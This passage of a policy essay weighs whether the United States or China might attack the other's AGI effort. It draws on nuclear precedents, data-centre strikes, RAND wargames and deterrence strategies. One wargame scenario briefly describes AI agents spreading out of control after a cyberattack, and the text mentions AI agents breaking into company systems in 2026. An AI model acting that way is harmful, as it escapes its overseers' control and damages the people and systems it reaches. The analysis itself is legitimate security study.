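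The other variables mostly discourage an attack today. A strike on data centres would leave the rival's researchers and algorithms intact, and it would do less damage if the data centres were dispersed, fortified and redundant, as RAND recommends. The consequences could be catastrophic. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might still attack, but only if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and that they could use force without starting a general war. Few leaders would believe both about a nuclear power.

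The finding about monopolies can be reconciled with the expected-value test, in which the trailing country had more to gain from an attack, because that test assumed that both countries were equally sure of what AGI could do and equally able to attack. A country that already had AGI would know its worth, while one trying to prevent AGI would have to rely on a forecast. Having AGI might also give a country better cyberweapons and defences. The monopolist would still face a nuclear-armed rival, so although it is more likely to attack than a country trying to prevent AGI, both attacks are unlikely.

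*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later RAND version of the study, still says that war is improbable but slightly changes the wording, comparing the likelihood of preventive "attacks", a term that can include sabotage and cyberattacks. A government could reasonably accept that war is improbable and still expect someone to tamper with its training runs.

Clark argues that advisers who convince government leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may make an attack more likely, but that keeping leaders uninformed is not much safer. Uninformed leaders might learn the same thing during a crisis, with no time to check it.

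### What earlier attacks achieved

Governments have faced a similar decision over nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave threat, and he asked Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union might help stop it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. A State Department study the next year argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power, and that bombing the programme would only postpone it. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

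The United States had the bombers to attack China's nuclear plants in both years. The case for using them weakened when officials asked what China could do with a few nuclear weapons, much as Fearon asks what a country could do with AGI. American analysts had also expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium, so the United States could not have been sure of hitting the right plants.

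On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor because Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed Iraq would use it to make bombs for use against Israel. The strike ended any chance of getting plutonium from that reactor and delayed a plutonium bomb by some years, but it may have sped up Iraq's path to a uranium bomb. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons, and that the attack turned a hesitant Iraqi effort into a determined one. Iraq secretly began to enrich uranium, and by 1991 it was probably within a few years of a bomb, before war and inspections stopped it.

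The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, was an attempt to slow Iran's nuclear programme without bombing it. It destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. American officials said it set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Outside analysts think the delay was much shorter, because Iran replaced the machines within months and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising.

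In June 2025 Israel said that Iran was close to a bomb, although the American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed leading scientists, and the United States then bombed three sites, including one deep inside a mountain. An early American intelligence estimate was that the attacks had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Within nine months the United States was fighting a much larger war with Iran.

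A delay of a year or two is modest for a bomb programme that takes a decade, but in AI it would be longer than the whole American lead of four to eight months. A Chinese attack that held American companies back for a year could put China ahead, and an American attack that did the same to China could more than double the lead. An attack on AI therefore looks tempting if it would cause as long a delay as in the nuclear cases, but a damaged AI company may recover faster. Enriching uranium again takes special machines and much time, whereas a company could move its training to another data centre.

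### Attacking a country that has nuclear weapons

None of these targets had nuclear weapons when the attacker made its decision. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or considered doing so. It found that states were more likely to do either when the two had fought before, when their foreign policies differed widely, and when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. From an American perspective, all three conditions could apply to China, counting the Korean War. But the study covers only programmes in countries without nuclear weapons, so it provides little evidence about whether Washington would attack a country that has hundreds of them.

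The closest precedent is from 1969. After border clashes with China, which had tested a hydrogen bomb two years earlier, Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The Nixon administration opposed the idea, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that leaders might still risk nuclear war over a decisive advantage, as Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike that some of his advisers wanted. He also had photographs of the missiles, whereas a photograph of a data centre would not show what its AI could do.

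Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy Russian bombers in June 2025, and two weeks later an Iranian missile wrecked laboratories at Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science. Limited strikes on a nuclear power's research are therefore possible. But Ukraine and Iran were already at war with their targets, so these attacks are weak evidence that a government at peace would start a war over AI.

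### Data centres in recent wars

Armies have already attacked data centres. Microsoft reported that Russia hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in its 2022 invasion. The missile did much less harm than it might have because Ukraine had recently changed its law to let the government move data abroad. In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* claims that the strikes knocked some American military capabilities offline.

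In both wars the attacker wanted to hurt an enemy it was already fighting, not to stop anyone from building AGI. The countries where the strikes landed had no nuclear weapons. The strikes do show that a large commercial data centre is hard to protect, even in a region full of missile defences, and that an army may now consider one an ordinary wartime target.

### RAND's exercises

Real leaders have not faced this decision, so RAND has asked other people to role-play it. Its "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours and need no preparation. In each one, 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, play the president's most senior security advisers. They discuss a crisis over two turns and recommend what the president should do.

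Predd and colleagues ran one scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. In it, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company says its system has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some wanted to give AI companies access to classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage.

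Players' advice depended on how they answered that last question. Those who thought AGI gave such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up American work. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

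This supports the claim that beliefs matter, but it doesn't show how far real leaders would go. An "aggressive" response need not involve bombing. RAND didn't assign beliefs at random, so people who already favoured confrontation may have been more inclined to believe in a decisive advantage. Every player was on the American side, so nobody had to decide what Beijing would do.

In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that are spreading out of control. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that in four runs of the game, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that guessed wrong could attack China for something China had not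 done. The scenario is less far-fetched than it was in 2025, because AI agents broke into real companies' systems in several incidents in 2026.

### Protect, threaten, reassure

Karl Mueller's essay for Kreps and colleagues is about how a country can avoid being attacked. He lists many possible targets (laboratories, chip factories, power lines, models, researchers and even investors) and methods of attack, from missiles to assassination and psychological warfare. He groups the defences into three approaches.

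The first is to **protect** the targets, so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. A country can intercept attackers, hide or fortify its facilities, and keep spares so that no single loss is fatal. These measures don't depend on anyone believing a threat or a promise. But they burden the country before any attack, often by slowing its own research, and an attacker can strike whatever is left unprotected.

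Protection also works poorly against attacks that bring the attacker almost no losses. Suppose an attacker values success at 100 and has a 5 percent chance of achieving it, for an expected gain of 5. A missile strike that would bring losses of 10 is not worth trying, but a cyberattack that would bring losses of 1 is. If better defences halved the chance of success, the expected gain would fall to 2.5, and the cyberattack would still be worthwhile.

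Mueller's next approach is to **threaten** retaliation. The United States and China already have the forces for this, so it may be cheaper than protecting everything. The threat has to extend beyond the attacker's AI industry, because the attacker may have less to lose there. It is hard to make such a threat believable for small attacks. A government would hardly use nuclear weapons over a corrupted training run, and if it specifies which attacks would trigger retaliation, the rival can safely carry out anything less.

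To deter an attack, a country also has to be able to tell who attacked it. In the same example, the cyberattack has an expected net gain of 4. A threat to retaliate with 20 in damage would deter the attacker only if it thought its chance of being caught and punished was above 20 percent. Mueller thinks better tools for tracing attacks are worth having under any strategy, because they make threats more credible without frightening anyone who doesn't plan to attack.

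A government can make its threat of retaliation more credible by putting valuable facilities near cities, because an attacker would then expect a stronger response. Supporters of MAIM instead want data centres far from cities, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. A government therefore has to choose between making attacks less likely and making them less deadly.

The last approach is to **reassure** the rival, so that it prefers leaving the country alone to attacking it. American and Chinese companies might develop some AI together, or the United States might work with allies that Beijing expected to restrain Washington. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that when a country's words and actions conflict, rivals will judge it by its actions. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well, because a single large concession leaves the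 rival with nothing to lose afterwards.

Any real strategy would mix all three, and they can conflict. A country can't make its data centres both safe from attack and vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's fear, but it also improves the rival's ability to attack. For the United States, spare capacity and better tracing seem the best place to start, because they threaten nobody and don't require Chinese trust. However, private companies own most of the data centres, and they may resist paying for spare capacity they hope never to need.

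### What Beijing appears to believe

Most public evidence suggests that China's leaders do not expect a decisive AGI soon. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about adoption, with targets of more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Kyle Chan's testimony and Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips suggest the same.

This would fit what Mueller calls a "fast follower" strategy, in which China copies American research instead of attacking it. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. He offers both as possibilities and has no inside knowledge of Beijing's plans.

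Some Chinese companies have AI goals that go beyond the government's plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that his company's eventual aim is superintelligence. Executives have customers and investors to impress, so these statements are weak evidence of the Communist Party's aims, but they do show that building AGI or superintelligence has prominent supporters in China.

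If American companies keep their best models private and the United States cuts off China's access to rented chips, Beijing could conclude that following fast will not let it catch up. A leadership that now sees no reason to attack might then reconsider, even if its view of AGI had not changed.

Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND argued in August 2025 that AGI would probably increase tension between the United States and China, but both would also want to avoid an unwanted war. Neither could handle every misuse of AGI alone. This gives Beijing a reason to talk even if it comes to believe that AGI is decisive, although it would then trust American promises less.

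### What Washington appears to believe

American statements are more dramatic and less consistent. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI "wins" sounds like a belief in decisive advantage. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits", which describes a large market share better than a wonder weapon. A month later David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that predictions of one AI rapidly improving itself and leaving all others behind had not come true.

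Some strategists outside the government discuss an attack. Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former Obama administration official, says in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the United States should prepare for the possibility that China is about to reach AGI first. According to TechRadar, his options include sabotage, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and finally missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous choice. He also wants agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify such measures.

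A government can plan for an attack without wanting one, and the preparation Stokes describes might prevent a rash decision by showing officials how little they know. But Chinese leaders who took the report as a guide to American intentions would have more reason to protect their data centres and prepare an attack of their own. TechRadar asks whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres, and Stokes's reasoning seems to justify that too.

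For now, neither government seems to hold the belief that would make a preventive attack likely. Perry World House argues that leaders who understood how hard it is to win decisive victories would see little reason for preventive conflict over AGI. This is reassuring only as long as leaders' views don't change. Many of the American officials who handle a crisis over AGI may be thinking about a first-mover advantage for the first time, as some of RAND's players probably were.

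### Taiwan

Taiwan makes an attack harder to predict and to interpret. TSMC's factories there make nearly all the chips American AI depends on, so China could slow American AI without attacking the United States. If America's stock of AI chips were doubling every year, a blockade that cut off new chips for a year would leave it with half the computing power it had expected. Existing chips would keep working, and TSMC's factories in Arizona could make up some of the loss.

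China would suffer as well, because nearly half of its AI compute comes from smuggled or rented chips, most of which TSMC made. But Huawei could continue to produce its own chips, and China has less reason to keep Taiwan's factories safe when stricter American controls prevent it from buying their best chips.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris called Intelligence Rising, played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The ruling reflects what the game's designers think China would do, and no Chinese official had to make the decision. Still, the reasoning is plausible, and a government planning to cut off all chip exports to a rival should take it into account.

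China might invade or blockade Taiwan for reasons unrelated to chips, since its claim to the island is much older than the AI race. Mueller notes that in such a war either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its opponent or force it to give in. American leaders would then have to judge whether China was fighting for Taiwan or trying to stop AGI. If they thought it was trying to stop AGI, they might expect strikes on American data centres next and attack first. If the United States defended Taiwan, China's leaders would likewise be unable to tell whether it was protecting the island or its lead in AI.
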